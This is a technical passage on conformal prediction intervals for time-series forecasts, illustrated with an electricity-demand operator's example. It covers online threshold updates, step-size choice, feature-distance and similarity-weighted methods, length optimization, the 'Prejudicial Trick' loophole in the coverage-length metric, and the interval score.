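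qₜ₊₁ = qₜ + η[err − α + x f′(x)], where f(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−cx)).

η is the step size, and the constant c sets the distance at which the extra term is largest. The term is positive after a miss and negative after a hit, and it fades for extreme errors, so one faulty meter reading has little effect. Its size never exceeds 0.224. At a 90% target, a miss moves the threshold up by between 0.9η and 1.12η, and a hit moves it down by between 0.1η and 0.32η. The term speeds up widening by at most about 25%, but it can triple the speed of narrowing.

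This lowers coverage. In the long run, the average of the bracket must be zero, so the miss rate equals α minus the average of x f′(x). Since most outcomes are hits, that average tends to be negative, which puts the miss rate above α. Wu and colleagues' general bound therefore has a term that doesn't shrink with time, which they limit by choosing a small c. Huang and Qiu found that c = 1 failed to reach the target coverage on their datasets and used c = 0.2.

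Replacing FFDCI's own offset rule with the ECI update gave small but useful gains. On solar power, coverage rose from 89.8% to 90.8% and the intervals became 3.5% shorter. On electricity, coverage rose from 89.3% to 90.2%, but the intervals became 2.6% longer.

Wu and colleagues also prove that, at a 90% target, any ten consecutive outcomes contain at most one miss. This guarantee requires a step size more than 20 times the largest possible score, so a single miss raises the threshold by more than 18 times that score and makes the intervals too wide to be useful.

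PID control, named after the proportional, integral and derivative terms of industrial controllers, combines three signals. Liu, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient conformal prediction intervals for time series*, write the threshold as

qₜ₊₁ = max{0, qᴾₜ₊₁ + K tan(Iₜ log t/(tC)) + ŝₜ₊₁}.

- qᴾ is a running threshold that rises after a miss and falls after a hit. Its step is proportional to the range of recent scores, so it adapts to the units of the data.
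- Iₜ is the sum of err − α so far. The tangent makes the correction increasingly strong as excess misses or hits accumulate, and the constants K and C set its strength.
- ŝₜ₊₁ is a forecast of the next score, usually from past scores.

Replacing ŝ with a width model combines FFDCI's use of features with stronger feedback. According to *conformalForecast*, PID control has a long-run guarantee at each horizon under delayed feedback if the scores are bounded and the integral term is strong enough.

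PID control has several settings to choose, and coverage is a poor guide to choosing them. In one of Liu and colleagues' simulations, 343 settings gave coverage between 90.1% and 90.9%, but their interval widths differed. Their method runs all the settings side by side and averages the thresholds. A setting loses weight when its intervals are wide or miss the outcome, and the penalty for a miss rises whenever the averaged interval misses. The average width was 0.352, compared with 0.360 for a standard setting and 0.348 for the best setting in hindsight. Narrowing the intervals by about 2% hardly justifies running 343 controllers, especially since the method handles only one-step-ahead forecasts.

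### Choosing the step size

A large step adapts quickly but makes the intervals fluctuate for no good reason, while a very small step leaves them almost fixed. Gibbs and Candès analyze this trade-off in a model where the environment changes randomly and the ideal level α* changes with it. Their bound on the average squared coverage error is smallest at

γ = √(2E|α*ₜ₊₁ − α*ₜ|).

The paper's step size of 0.005 is best if the ideal level moves by about 0.0000125 per time step. Even then, and with an otherwise perfect quantile function, the bound allows a typical coverage error of seven percentage points.

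With a delay of j time steps, El Halabi and Brandt's version of the formula uses the change over j time steps, which suggests larger step sizes for longer horizons. In their simulations, however, the best step size often shrank as the delay grew. They generated errors in which each value is φ times the previous one plus noise, and defined the memory length as −1/log φ, the time over which the correlation falls to 37%. Large step sizes worked best when the delay was much shorter than the memory length. Once the delay approached the memory length, the best step size fell sharply, often to the smallest value they tried. The formula increases the step size for any change over the delay, even when the outcomes that arrive contain no information about that change.

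If the correlation between errors falls by a tenth each hour, the memory length is about 9.5 hours. A one-hour-ahead interval can then adapt quickly, but a 24-hour-ahead interval should adapt slowly. When errors are independent, adaptation only makes the intervals worse. Raising γ from 0.001 to 0.128 made the interval score 7% worse and did not improve coverage.

The behavior of the additive offset can be roughly estimated if errors are normal with a 90% half-width of w, and whether one outcome falls inside its interval is independent of the others. Near the right offset, coverage changes by about 0.34/w per unit of half-width, so each update with step size γ corrects, on average, a share 0.34γ/w of the offset's remaining error. By standard results on delayed feedback, the offset starts to oscillate when the forecast horizon exceeds roughly w/γ steps.

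| Step size as a share of half-width | Hours to correct half of an error | Random variation in coverage (standard deviation) | Longest horizon without oscillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | 510 | 0.8 points | 270 hours |
| 1% | 200 | 1.2 points | 108 hours |
| 2% | 100 | 1.7 points | 54 hours |
| 4% | 50 | 2.5 points | 27 hours |
| 10% | 20 | 3.9 points | 10 hours |

FFDCI uses γ = 0.002, a cautious step of about 0.4% of a half-width of 0.5. For the operator's 24-hour horizon, 1% or 2% of the half-width is a sensible start. With a half-width of 1,300 MW and a 1% step, each miss adds 11.7 MW and each hit removes 1.3 MW. The factor in the multiplicative update is close to 1, so the corresponding step size there is 0.01.

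Shrinking the steps over time reduces random variation but also stops the intervals from adapting. Huang and Qiu tried a rule that divides γ by the square root of the sum of all past squared updates, so the step shrinks roughly as 1/√t. On the electricity data, coverage for the worst-covered client fell from 85.2% to 71.3%. *Conformal Annotation with Randomized Expert Review* (2026), which applies online updates to labeling cell types, likewise treats shrinking steps as an option for stability that is not always better than a constant step.

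The operator should choose the final step size by replaying past data. For example, they can fit the width model on 2021, then run the updates through 2022 with several step sizes, releasing each outcome only when it would have arrived. El Halabi and Brandt's selection rule works well here. Among the step sizes whose interval score is within 1% of the best, it takes the best-scoring one with at least 89% coverage. The replay year should include at least one heat wave or other abrupt change, because a quiet year will always favor the smallest step.

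## Using the features to measure distance or similarity instead

The width models described so far use regression to predict the size of the error from the features. Other methods use the same features without fitting a regression. Some measure how far the features would have to move for the forecast to be correct, and others use the errors from past cases with similar features. The simplest method groups cases by the forecast alone.

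### The distance to a correct forecast

Teng, Wen and colleagues (2022), in *Predictive Inference with Feature Conformal Prediction*, measure each error inside the network. For a case with features z and outcome y, the score is the size of the smallest change to z that would make the output part of the network, g, return y:

s = min ‖v − z‖ over all v with g(v) = y.

The method has three steps:

1. For each calibration case, start at v = z and take a fixed number of gradient steps that shrink (g(v) − y)². Record the distance between z and the end point as the score.
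2. Let Q be the k-th smallest score, with the same k as in the fixed-width recipe.
3. For a new case, find the range of g(v) over all v within distance Q of z. That range is the interval.

If g has several layers, the range has no simple formula. Teng and colleagues estimate it by replacing each nonlinear function with linear upper and lower bounds, so their interval can be longer than the exact range but not shorter. The score uses only the frozen network and the case itself, so the usual coverage guarantee holds for exchangeable data.

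They also prove that these intervals are shorter on average than constant-width ones if certain conditions hold. In their example, five cases need intervals of length 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, so at an 80% target the plain recipe gives every case a length of 4. In feature space, the same cases need distances of 1.1, 1.2, 1.1, 1.3 and 1.6, and the 80% quantile is 1.3. Mapping a distance of 1.3 back through the network gives lengths of 1.4, 2.3, 3.1, 3.8 and 4.9, which average 3.1. The average is shorter because the distances are nearly equal, so using one quantile for all of them adds little unnecessary length.

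The theorem's main condition is that the distances, converted into output units by a constant L, lie close to their quantile. Teng and colleagues checked this on real data but left out L, so the check proves little. Halving every feature and doubling the weights applied to them would halve one side of their comparison without changing any forecast or interval.

### Why a linear output layer gives one width

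Most deep forecasters end in a linear layer, ŷ = w·z + b. The shortest way to raise its output by y − ŷ is to move z along w, and the distance is

s = |y − ŷ| / ‖w‖.

Every score is then the absolute residual divided by ‖w‖. If q is the k-th smallest absolute residual, the k-th smallest score is Q = q/‖w‖. Moving z by up to Q changes the output by at most ‖w‖Q = q, so the interval is ŷ ± q for every input, as in the fixed-width recipe.

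When g is nonlinear, *Predictive Inference With Fast Feature Conformal Prediction* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) approximates g linearly, using its slope at z. The score is |y − ŷ|/‖∇g(z)‖ and the half-width is Q‖∇g(z)‖. This is a scale model in which the slope of g replaces the fitted scale.

The slope is a good scale when errors come from uncertainty in the features. Suppose the only feature is the forecast temperature, temperature forecasts have a standard error of 2 degrees, and demand rises by 100 MW per degree in quiet hours and 400 MW per degree at peak. The errors then have standard deviations of 200 and 800 MW, in the same one-to-four ratio as the slopes, so the method finds the correct widths of 329 and 1,316 MW. But if clouds make demand harder to predict without changing its mean, the slope may not change, and then the width won't either. A slope of zero is worse, because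 it makes a calibration case's score infinite and gives a new case an interval of zero width.

An operator whose forecaster has a linear output layer must therefore cut the network earlier, so that g includes at least one nonlinear layer. Forecasters that rescale their output by the input window's standard deviation are a partial exception. If g includes that step, the slope and the interval width are both proportional to that standard deviation. Dividing the residuals by the standard deviation has the same effect and requires no gradients.

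The evidence on lengths comes from tabular data. With a two-layer g, Teng and colleagues got intervals 5% to 34% shorter than constant ones on eight of ten datasets and the same length on the other two. With an untrained network the gain disappeared. Tang and colleagues' slope version ran 31 to 108 times faster than the original, which needed three to nine seconds per dataset. Their reported reductions in length are less reliable, because they chose the layer after seeing which one gave the shortest intervals. On three datasets they chose the last layer, which by their own account only reproduces the plain recipe, yet its intervals were 10% to 29% shorter than the plain recipe's. That gap must come from something other than the method, such as differences between training runs. In their layer-by-layer results, an earlier layer gave intervals 4% to 17% shorter than the last one on six of 11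 datasets.

### The time-series version

*Conformalized Time Series with Semantic Features* (Chen, Ren and Cheng, 2024) adapts the method to time series. The adapted method, CT-SSF, keeps the distance in feature space but weights the calibration cases unequally, so that Q reflects the cases most relevant to the current one. An attention mechanism scores how well the predicted outputs match the outcomes and turns the scores into weights that sum to one. These weights also guide the gradient steps that compute the distances.

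The table shows their average interval lengths at a 90% target for forecasts from an eight-layer recurrent network. HopCPT is an earlier method that learns similar weights but applies them to ordinary residuals. Average coverage was between 89.5% and 91.8% in every case.

| Dataset | Constant width | Feature distance, equal weights | HopCPT | CT-SSF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 0.83 | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.21 |
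| Stock price | 1.51 | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.19 |
| Weather | 0.034 | 0.023 | 0.017 | 0.012 |
| Wind speed | 2.65 | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.52 |

HopCPT achieves most of the reduction without measuring distance in feature space, so learned weights on ordinary errors may be the more useful idea. The interval lengths also depend heavily on where the operator cuts the network. On the weather data, a cut after the fourth layer gave a length of 0.012, while a cut after the third gave 0.034, no better than a constant width. Chen and colleagues recommend choosing the cut on validation data, which leaves less data for calibration.

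Two problems make these results hard to rely on. The theorem on coverage and length assumes that the weights are independent of the scores, but the method learns the weights from the data, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. Their printed algorithm also uses the outcomes of the test cases to set the weights and move the features, and an operator doesn't have those outcomes when issuing the interval. If the experiments followed the printed version, the reported lengths are too optimistic. Huang and Qiu, who call the method CF-SST, include it as a baseline in their experiments.

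### When the output has many steps

The cases above have a single outcome, but a day-ahead forecast has 24. The change to the features needed to reproduce all 24 at once can be very large even when every forecast error is small.

Suppose a linear output layer forecasts 5 p.m. demand as z₁ and 6 p.m. demand as z₁ + 0.1z₂. The two forecasts are similar, as they usually are for adjacent hours. If both outcomes are 100 MW above their forecasts, raising z₁ by 100 makes the forecasts match the outcomes. If the first is 100 MW above and the second 100 MW below, z₁ must rise by 100 and z₂ must fall by 2,000, which is a distance of about 2,002. When more than a tenth of calibration days have errors of this kind, Q is at least that large, and the 5 p.m. interval becomes ±2,002 MW or wider even though the errors are only 100 MW. With more future steps than features, an exact match is usually impossible.

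Tang and colleagues avoid this by scoring each output separately with its own slope. That fixes the size of the change, but with a linear output layer the interval width is again constant at each horizon.

### Weighting past errors by similarity

Weighted calibration keeps the ordinary residuals but changes how much each one counts. The operator adds up the weights of the past errors, starting from the smallest error, and sets q to the error at which the sum reaches 90%. The new case also gets a small weight, placed at an error of infinity.

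In the running example, equal weights give a q of 829 MW for every hour. Weights that fall only on past peak hours give the correct q of 1,316 MW at peak. If the similarity measure is poor and half the weight falls on quiet hours, q is 1,025 MW and peak coverage is 80%.

The theory of calibration beyond exchangeability, by Barber, Candès and colleagues, supports weights like these. For fixed weights, the coverage shortfall is at most a weighted sum over the calibration cases, where each term measures how much the data's distribution changes when that case and the new one are swapped. Recent cases often get large weights, but *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Time Series Forecasting* (2025) points out that a heat wave may resemble one from two years ago more than it resembles the day before yesterday. Comparing features can identify that earlier heat wave, but it leaves a smaller sample.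 If the weight is spread evenly over 50 independent cases, coverage varies by about four percentage points from one such set to another. Weights that depend on the new case's features also aren't fixed, so the bound doesn't apply to them directly.

### Attention weights learned online

Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention-Based Feature Online Conformal Prediction for Time Series*, combine the feature distance with similarity weights and an online update of the quantile level. At each time t, their method does the following:

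1. Compute the feature distances of the last L cases, with L = 100 in the main experiments.
2. Compare the current features zₜ with each past vector zₜ₋τ. Two learned matrices, W_q and W_k, project the vectors to 32 numbers each, and the weight aτ is proportional to exp(β⟨zₜW_q, zₜ₋τW_k⟩), where β is a constant.
3. Multiply these weights by L/(L + 1), and put the remaining 1/(L + 1) at infinity.
4. Take the weighted quantile of the distances at the current level and map it back to an interval.
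5. When the outcome arrives, update the level as in adaptive conformal inference, and retrain W_q and W_k.

The retraining uses gradient descent to reduce the squared difference between the new score sₜ and the weighted average Σ aτsₜ₋τ of past scores. Past cases whose scores help predict the new one therefore gain weight. This needs no separate set of errors for fitting, although Zhu and colleagues first train the matrices on the forecaster's training data, where errors can be unrealistically small.

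Long-run coverage follows from the level update alone and holds for any weights. The length theorem states that the time-averaged interval is shorter with feature distances than with ordinary residuals under the same weighting. It has three conditions, which must hold on average over time:

- Mapping each feature distance back to the output gives lengths whose quantile is not much larger than that of the ordinary error lengths.
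- The distances lie closer to their quantile, after conversion to output units, than the mapped-back lengths lie to theirs.
- A distance equal to the quantile gives about the same length for the current input as for the inputs in the window, and the difference shrinks as the window grows.

A linear output layer always violates the second condition, because it multiplies all distances by the same constant. The theorem also uses one sequence of quantile levels for both methods, although in practice each method would update its level after its own misses. The theorem does not show that attention weights shorten the prediction intervals.

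The paper leaves that question to its experiments, which used one artificial series and four real ones: air quality, electricity transfers between two Australian states, daily bike rentals and wind speed. The forecaster had a two-layer feature extractor and a two-layer output part with 50 features. Coverage approached 90% for all methods. Feature distances gave much shorter intervals than residuals, and attention shortened them further. The 88% in the abstract is the largest reduction in interval length compared with the plain online method, which uses residuals and equal weights.

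Several aspects of the set-up favor large reductions. In the artificial series, the noise alternates between a standard deviation of about 1.2 and one of about 12, and the input is 3 in one regime and 21 in the other, so similarity is easy to detect. The series also has 50 outputs that share a single score, which can put the baseline at a disadvantage. In an image task of Teng and colleagues that also used a shared score, the constant-width intervals averaged 40.15 and the feature-based ones 1.03, because one badly fitted pixel widened the interval for every pixel. An operator who calibrates each horizon separately doesn't start from such a weak baseline. The test periods were also short, at about 110 to 300 steps.

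Larger feature vectors widened the feature-based intervals and narrowed the residual-based ones, which suggests that feature-based intervals may work poorly for forecasters with 256 or 512 features. A window of 100 hours covers only about four days, so it cannot include the heat wave of two years ago. In the artificial series, lengthening the window beyond 80 steps, the longest a regime lasted, did not help.

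### Retrieving the most similar cases

*RareCP* (Heurich, Granz and Landgraf, 2026) searches a much longer record, which holds the input window and signed residual of every calibration case. For a new forecast, several small models, called experts, each select the k most similar past windows and weight their residuals by similarity. Another small network sets the weight of each expert. The 5% and 95% quantiles of the combined residuals, added to the forecast, give a 90% interval that can be longer on one side. The level again adapts online.

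The method does not use the forecaster's internal features, so it also works with a provider that returns only forecasts. An operator with access to the features z could store them instead of the window.

The number of retrieved cases K sets the balance between relevance and noise. Under their assumptions, the error in the estimated residual distribution is of order

K^(−1/2) + (K/n)^(β/d),

plus a term for dependence over time. Here n is the number of stored cases, β measures how smoothly the error distribution changes between similar cases, and d is the effective dimension of the space in which the method compares them. With n = 17,520, K = 200 and β = 1, the first term is 0.07. The second is 0.11 for d = 2 but 0.64 for d = 10. Nearest neighbors in 512 raw features may therefore not be similar enough to help, and for this reason a learned low-dimensional comparison matters.

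Heurich and colleagues train the experts by leaving out one calibration case at a time, building its interval from other cases, and reducing a smooth version of the interval score. They then use the same cases' residuals to form the final intervals. Their theory requires separate data for these two steps, but they argue that small calibration sets have too few cases to split, and they expect splitting to help when there is more data.

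The RareCP experiments used up to 22 datasets from GIFT-Eval, a collection of forecasting benchmarks, with an 80% coverage target and forecasts from three foundation models and a classical statistical model. RareCP achieved better interval scores than recent conformal methods while maintaining coverage, and it was competitive with the foundation models' own quantiles. All forecasts were one step ahead, so the results don't show how well retrieval works with a 24-hour delay.

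### Grouping by the forecast

In *Probabilistic Forecasting*, Hasson, Wang and colleagues (2021) measure similarity using only the forecast itself. Their Level Set Forecaster sorts past cases by forecast and splits them into bins that each hold at least a set number of cases. For a new forecast, it finds the bin with the closest forecasts and returns quantiles of the outcomes in that bin.

They prove that the estimated distribution converges to the true one if the forecaster converges to the true mean, the data are independent and the minimum bin size is (ln n)². For the operator's 17,520 fitting cases, that is about 95 cases per bin and 180 bins. The proof also assumes that cases with nearly the same mean have nearly the same distribution. Demand can easily violate this assumption, since a cold morning and a hot evening may both have a forecast of 15,000 MW but very different errors.

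The intervals from Hasson and colleagues needed calibration. On ten tabular datasets with a 90% target, their coverage ranged from 76% to 95%, compared with 87% to 92% for constant-width conformal intervals. One likely cause is that the bins hold outcomes from the forecaster's training data. They suggest passing the quantiles to conformalized quantile regression. The operator should also fill the bins from the fitting set. The method returns past outcomes, so it can't predict demand above the historical maximum unless the bins store residuals instead.

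The quantiles can still be good. Hasson and colleagues added quantiles to the winning point forecasts of M5, a large forecasting competition, and compared them with the top five entries in M5's separate uncertainty contest. Their quantiles ranked fourth of the six by average quantile loss on the individual series.

### When to prefer these methods to a width model

A few hundred held-out cases give a width model little data to fit. The slope score needs no fitting set, so every case can go to calibration, but it needs a nonlinear output part and errors that grow with the slope. Level sets with three or four bins are a safer first attempt when errors mostly grow with demand. Retrieval also works poorly with small samples, because 50 neighbors out of 200 cases are hardly local.

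Retrieval is more attractive when the operator has years of data and conditions recur. It can use new errors as soon as the outcomes arrive, whereas a width model needs refitting to learn a new pattern. The operator can also inspect the past hours that determined an interval, which helps when someone questions it.

Comparing features takes more computation as the record and the number of variables grow. For 11 zones, comparing 512 features with those of 17,520 stored cases takes about 100 million multiplications, which is trivial once an hour. For 800 traffic sensors, each with its own features, it takes about 7 billion per forecast, compared with about 320 million for a width model of FFDCI's size. The method of Zhu and colleagues compares only 100 cases but also retrains its weights at every step.

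For the operator in the running example, with two years of fitting data and a linear output layer, a width model is still the better starting point. The neighbors' average error and the window's standard deviation may still help as extra inputs, which the operator can check by comparing the pinball loss on later data with and without them.

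## Weighing shorter intervals against coverage

Any method can shorten its intervals by covering less. If errors are normally distributed, intervals that cover 88% of outcomes, the lowest coverage that Huang and Qiu accept as valid, are 5.5% shorter than intervals that cover 90%. Many of the differences that researchers report between methods are smaller than that. Giving up one percentage point of coverage shortens intervals more at higher targets, by 2.8% at 90%, 4.0% at 95% and 9.7% at 99%.

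Interval lengths are therefore comparable only at equal coverage. To compare two methods, the operator can multiply each method's interval widths by its own constant, chosen so that exactly 90% of test outcomes fall inside. This matching removed the 40% excess length of the ensemble of variance heads from Jordahn and colleagues. The constants depend on the test outcomes, so matched lengths are useful only for comparison. Coverage before matching shows whether a method reaches 90% on its own.

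### The shortest intervals with 90% coverage

Even at equal coverage, the shortest intervals may not be the ones the operator wants. Suppose that half of all cases are easy, with normal errors of standard deviation 1, and half are hard, with standard deviation 4. Let a and b be the half-widths for easy and hard cases. With Φ for the normal distribution function, overall coverage is

½[2Φ(a) − 1] + ½[2Φ(b/4) − 1],

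and the average length is a + b. Many pairs (a, b) give exactly 90%.

Covering 90% of all outcomes with a single interval width requires half-widths of a = b = 5.13, for a length of 10.25. These intervals cover practically every easy outcome and 80% of the hard ones. Covering 90% of each half requires a = 1.645 for the easy cases and b = 6.58 for the hard ones. The lengths are then 3.29 and 13.16, which average 8.22.

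The average can still fall. Write φ for the normal density. Raising a by a tiny amount ε adds ε to the average length and φ(a)·ε to coverage, while raising b by ε adds the same length but only ¼φ(b/4)·ε of coverage. At the equal-coverage widths, those rates are 0.103 and 0.026. Length moved from the hard cases to the easy ones therefore buys four times as much coverage as it gives up. The gain runs out only when the two rates are equal:

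φ(a) = ¼φ(b/4), which simplifies to a² = (b/4)² + 2 ln 4.

Together with the 90% requirement, this gives a = 2.16 and b = 5.50. The intervals have lengths 4.32 and 11.00, which average 7.66, and they cover 97% of easy cases and 83% of hard ones. The density of the outcome is 0.0388 at the ends of both intervals, and each interval contains exactly the outcomes whose density is above that threshold.

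Under the same rule, the shortest valid intervals can be empty for the hardest cases. A normal density with standard deviation σ peaks at 0.399/σ, which is below the 0.0388 cutoff once σ exceeds 10.3, so a few cases with σ that large would get empty intervals.

In the running example, the threshold rule gives ±413 MW in quiet hours and ±977 MW at peak. The average length is 1,202 MW, 9% less than with equal coverage, but peak coverage drops to 78%. A stormy hour with a standard deviation above about 1,700 MW would get no interval. These intervals would suit an operator for whom every miss costs the same, regardless of size or timing, but not someone who schedules spare generation, for whom misses at peak cost more.

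### Minimizing length under chosen constraints

Kiyani, Pappas and Hassani (2024), in *Length Optimization in Conformal Prediction*, let the user decide how far this trade may go. Their method, CPL, minimizes average length subject to

E[f(X)·(1{Y ∈ C(X)} − (1 − α))] = 0 for every f in a chosen class,

where 1{·} is 1 if the statement holds and 0 otherwise. If the class contains only constants, the constraint is marginal coverage. If it contains an indicator for each of several groups, which may overlap, coverage must be 90% in every group. More generally, the class can be all weighted sums of a fixed list of functions of the input, such as the hour and the temperature.

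They prove that, with unlimited data, the shortest sets have the form

C(x) = {y : f(x)·p(y | x) ≥ 1}

for some f in the class, where p(y | x) is the density of the outcome given the input. One can read f(x) as a price, the amount of length that one more covered outcome is worth. In the two-group example, a constant price of 25.8 gives the common threshold of 0.0388 and the average length of 7.66. With one constraint per group, the price is 9.7 for easy cases and 38.8 for hard ones, and the result is the equal-coverage solution. That solution is also the shortest possible if coverage must be at least 90% for every single input, a standard fact that *Online selective conformal inference* (2025) restates for normal-type errors as a length proportional to σ(x).

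The density is unknown in practice, so CPL starts from a given score S, such as the absolute residual, and learns a threshold h(x) for it. Training alternates between two moves:

1. Adjust h by a few gradient steps to maximize the average price earned from covered cases minus the average length. A smooth curve replaces the jump between a hit and a miss so that gradients exist.
2. Adjust the prices f by a few gradient steps. The price rises wherever coverage is too low and falls wherever it is too high.

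In some experiments, h was a linear layer on the features of a frozen network, much like the width models here. Kiyani and colleagues fitted a linear head on the 768 features of GPT-2 to get a threshold for a larger language model's answers to multiple-choice questions.

On the 11 regression datasets that Romano and colleagues had used, CPL cut the average interval length from 1.81 to 1.68 with a fitted scale, and from 1.40 to 1.16 with the scores from conformalized quantile regression. Coverage was within 0.2 percentage points of 90% in all four cases, so the lengths are comparable. But CPL was constrained only on marginal coverage, so part of the reduction may come from moving misses to hard cases. A second experiment, on artificial data with 20 overlapping groups, is more reassuring because CPL came close to 90% coverage in every group. Its intervals were much shorter than those of an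 earlier method with the same group coverage, and nearly as short as the theoretical optimum.

Kiyani and colleagues do not prove that CPL's intervals have optimal length on a finite sample. Their bound on the coverage error shrinks like 1/√n but grows with the complexity of the thresholds that h can represent. For a linear head on 512 features and a year of hourly data, the bound is roughly 100 percentage points, which is too loose to be useful. An operator who tries CPL should train it on the fitting set and then apply ordinary split conformal calibration to its thresholds on separate data. Using the absolute residual as the score also limits CPL to symmetric intervals.

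Later work addresses both problems. *Finite-Sample Optimal Conformal Prediction Sets under Covariate Shift* (2026) studies which calibrated rule has the smallest expected length at a fixed calibration size when the inputs change between calibration and use. Its score uses the inverse of an estimated density, the quantity in the optimal rule above. If the density has two peaks, the resulting set can be two separate pieces. Its sets were shorter than those of two density-based competitors in most of the low-coverage and strong-shift settings tested, though the methods' achieved coverage differed somewhat at the same nominal level. For classification, *Singleton-Optimized Conformal Prediction* (2025) also targets the chance that a set contains exactly one label, because a set's usefulness depends on more than average size.

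### The Prejudicial Trick

The length-optimal intervals at least use real information about which cases are hard. Min, Lu and colleagues (2026) show in *Questioning the Coverage-Length Metric in Conformal Prediction* that a method can shorten the average interval without any information. In their example, 60% of patients recover within four years and 80% within five. One doctor tells every patient "0 to 4 years". Another says "0 to 5 years" with probability 0.75 and "0 to 0 years" otherwise. Both are right 60% of the time (0.75 × 80% = 60% for the second doctor). But the second doctor's intervals average 3.75 years instead of 4, and a quarter of the patients, chosen at random, are told they will recover immediately.

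The general version, called the Prejudicial Trick, works with any conformal method. It uses a probability p between 1 − α and 1. With probability p, it outputs the method's interval at the higher level (1 − α)/p, and otherwise it outputs a single point. At a 90% target with p = 0.95, 5% of cases get a useless interval and the rest get a 94.7% one.

For intervals of constant width, this trick shortens the average interval if errors are denser at the edge of the interval than they are on average inside it. In the doctors' example, 20% of patients recover in the fifth year, against an average of 15% in each of the first four, so adding the fifth year gains more coverage than an average earlier year. If large errors are always rarer than small ones, the trick makes the average interval longer, which Min and colleagues prove for normal errors. *Asymptotic length of conformal prediction intervals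 under different tail allocations* (2026) shows a related limit for outcomes with a heavy upper tail and a density that eventually only falls. As the target coverage approaches 100%, randomized sets can't be noticeably shorter on average than the best ordinary interval.

A biased forecaster meets the condition easily, because most of its errors are about as large as the bias. Min and colleagues deliberately added such biases to ten regression datasets, and the trick shortened the average interval on nine of them, by up to 5%. With p = 0.95, it can't shorten the average much more than that, because 95% of the intervals never get shorter. The experiments show that the loophole exists, but not that it explains large published gains.

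Checking coverage by group would not expose the trick. Because the empty intervals fall at random, a method that covers 90% of every group still does so with the trick. On a dataset of bike rentals, coverage in the worst month rose from 82.6% to 85.7%.

Suppose a scale model outputs almost zero for a random 5% of cases and an ordinary width for the others. The ratios of error to width are then enormous for those 5%, so the 90th percentile of all ratios is the 94.7th percentile of the rest. Calibration therefore gives the 5% almost no interval and gives the rest intervals that cover 94.7% of them. Nobody trains a scale model to do this, but training is random, and two runs can give the same hour different widths for reasons unrelated to how hard it is to forecast. An operator who retrains the width model ten times and reports the shortest result is exploiting that noise. If average length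 varies between runs with a standard deviation of 2%, the shortest of ten runs will be about 3% shorter than the typical one, while coverage hardly changes.

As a check, Min and colleagues propose interval stability, the average over inputs of

Var(length of C(x)),

where the variance is over repeated runs on the same input and calibration data. For the second doctor it is 0.75 × 0.25 × 5² = 4.7, a standard deviation of 2.2 years. For a constant-width method it is zero. On all ten datasets, a scale model retrained on each run had a nonzero value, and on two of them the value was higher than the trick's. Only this ordering is informative, because the published values are far smaller than the formula implies for the published lengths.

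Stability must be measured across retraining runs, because a width model that is trained once and then fixed always gives the same widths. Even then, it doesn't detect arbitrary rules that involve no randomness. For example, a rule that outputs an empty interval whenever the forecast, in whole megawatts, is divisible by 20 would affect about 5% of hours and still have a stability of zero. Constant widths also have perfect stability, so a good value doesn't show that the intervals are useful.

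### The interval score

The interval score, or Winkler score, makes the penalty for a miss proportional to its distance from the interval. For an interval from l to u at target 1 − α and an outcome y, it is

(u − l) + (2/α)(l − y) if y is below l,
(u − l) + (2/α)(y − u) if y is above u,

and just u − l if the interval contains y. Lower is better. At a 90% target, each megawatt outside the interval costs as much as 20 megawatts of length.

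Suppose the forecast at peak is 18,000 MW, and we compare intervals of ±850 MW and ±1,316 MW. If demand turns out to be 18,500 MW, both intervals contain it, and each score equals the interval's width, 1,700 and 2,632. If demand is 19,000 MW, the narrow interval misses by 150 MW and scores 1,700 + 20 × 150 = 4,700, while the wide one still scores 2,632. The average score over many hours shows whether the narrow interval's smaller width outweighs its extra penalties for misses.

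By the same balancing argument as for the pinball loss, the expected score is smallest at the 5% and 95% quantiles, because raising the upper end u by a tiny δ always adds δ to the score but subtracts (2/α)·δ only when the outcome is above u. This holds for each case separately, so covering hard cases less often and easy cases more often doesn't lower the expected score. Switching between two widths at random is also never better than always using their average, because the expected score is a convex function of the width.

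For intervals ŷ ± w around a frozen forecast, the interval score equals 2|y − ŷ| plus 2/α times the pinball loss of w. The first term doesn't depend on w, so ranking width models by interval score on the test data gives the same order as ranking them by pinball loss.

In the two-group example, the score reverses the ranking by length:

| Intervals | Length, easy / hard | Coverage, easy / hard | Average length | Average interval score |
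|---|---|---|---|---|
| One width | 10.25 / 10.25 | ~100% / 80% | 10.25 | 14.04 |
| Equal coverage | 3.29 / 13.16 | 90% / 90% | 8.22 | 10.31 |
| Shortest | 4.32 / 11.00 | 97% / 83% | 7.66 | 10.87 |

The score also penalizes the Prejudicial Trick. Min and colleagues give an example where the trick shortens the average interval. In it, the probability of an error of at most r is r² for r between 0 and 1. If one unit of error is 1,000 MW, the ordinary 90% interval is 1,897 MW long. The trick with p = 0.95 cuts the average length by 2.5%, to 1,849 MW, but raises the average score from 1,949 to 2,529 because the empty intervals miss by so much.

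Brehmer and Gneiting (2020), in *Scoring Interval Forecasts*, prove that this score is essentially the only one of its kind for equal-tailed intervals that treats both sides alike and does not depend on where zero lies on the scale. They also prove that, for broad classes of distributions, no score of this kind exists for the shortest interval. Their argument uses two distributions. The first has 90% of its probability spread evenly over 0 to 1, the second has 90% spread evenly over 0 to 2, and both have the rest spread over 2 to 5. The shortest 90% interval is [0, 1] for the first, but it is [0, 2] for the second and for every mixture of the two, however small the second's share. As that share rises from zero, the difference between the two intervals' expected scores changes linearly, from favoring [0, 1] to favoring [0, 2]. The intervals must therefore tie at some mixture, but [0, 2] should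 score better at every mixture. Whether such a score exists for mixtures of normal distributions is still an open question.

When errors are skewed, the shortest interval can score worse than the equal-tailed one. On the hot evenings of the earlier example, it is 22% shorter, but its average score is 2,582, against 2,382 for the equal-tailed interval. An operator who wants an unequal split of misses can still use this type of score, with a separate penalty for each side.

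A good interval score does not imply the right coverage. For count data, intervals with different coverage can tie. In an example from Brehmer and Gneiting, a quantity takes the values 0, 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities 0.1, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.1. At an 80% target, [1, 2] and [0, 3] have the same expected score, although [1, 2] covers 80% of outcomes and [0, 3] covers all of them.

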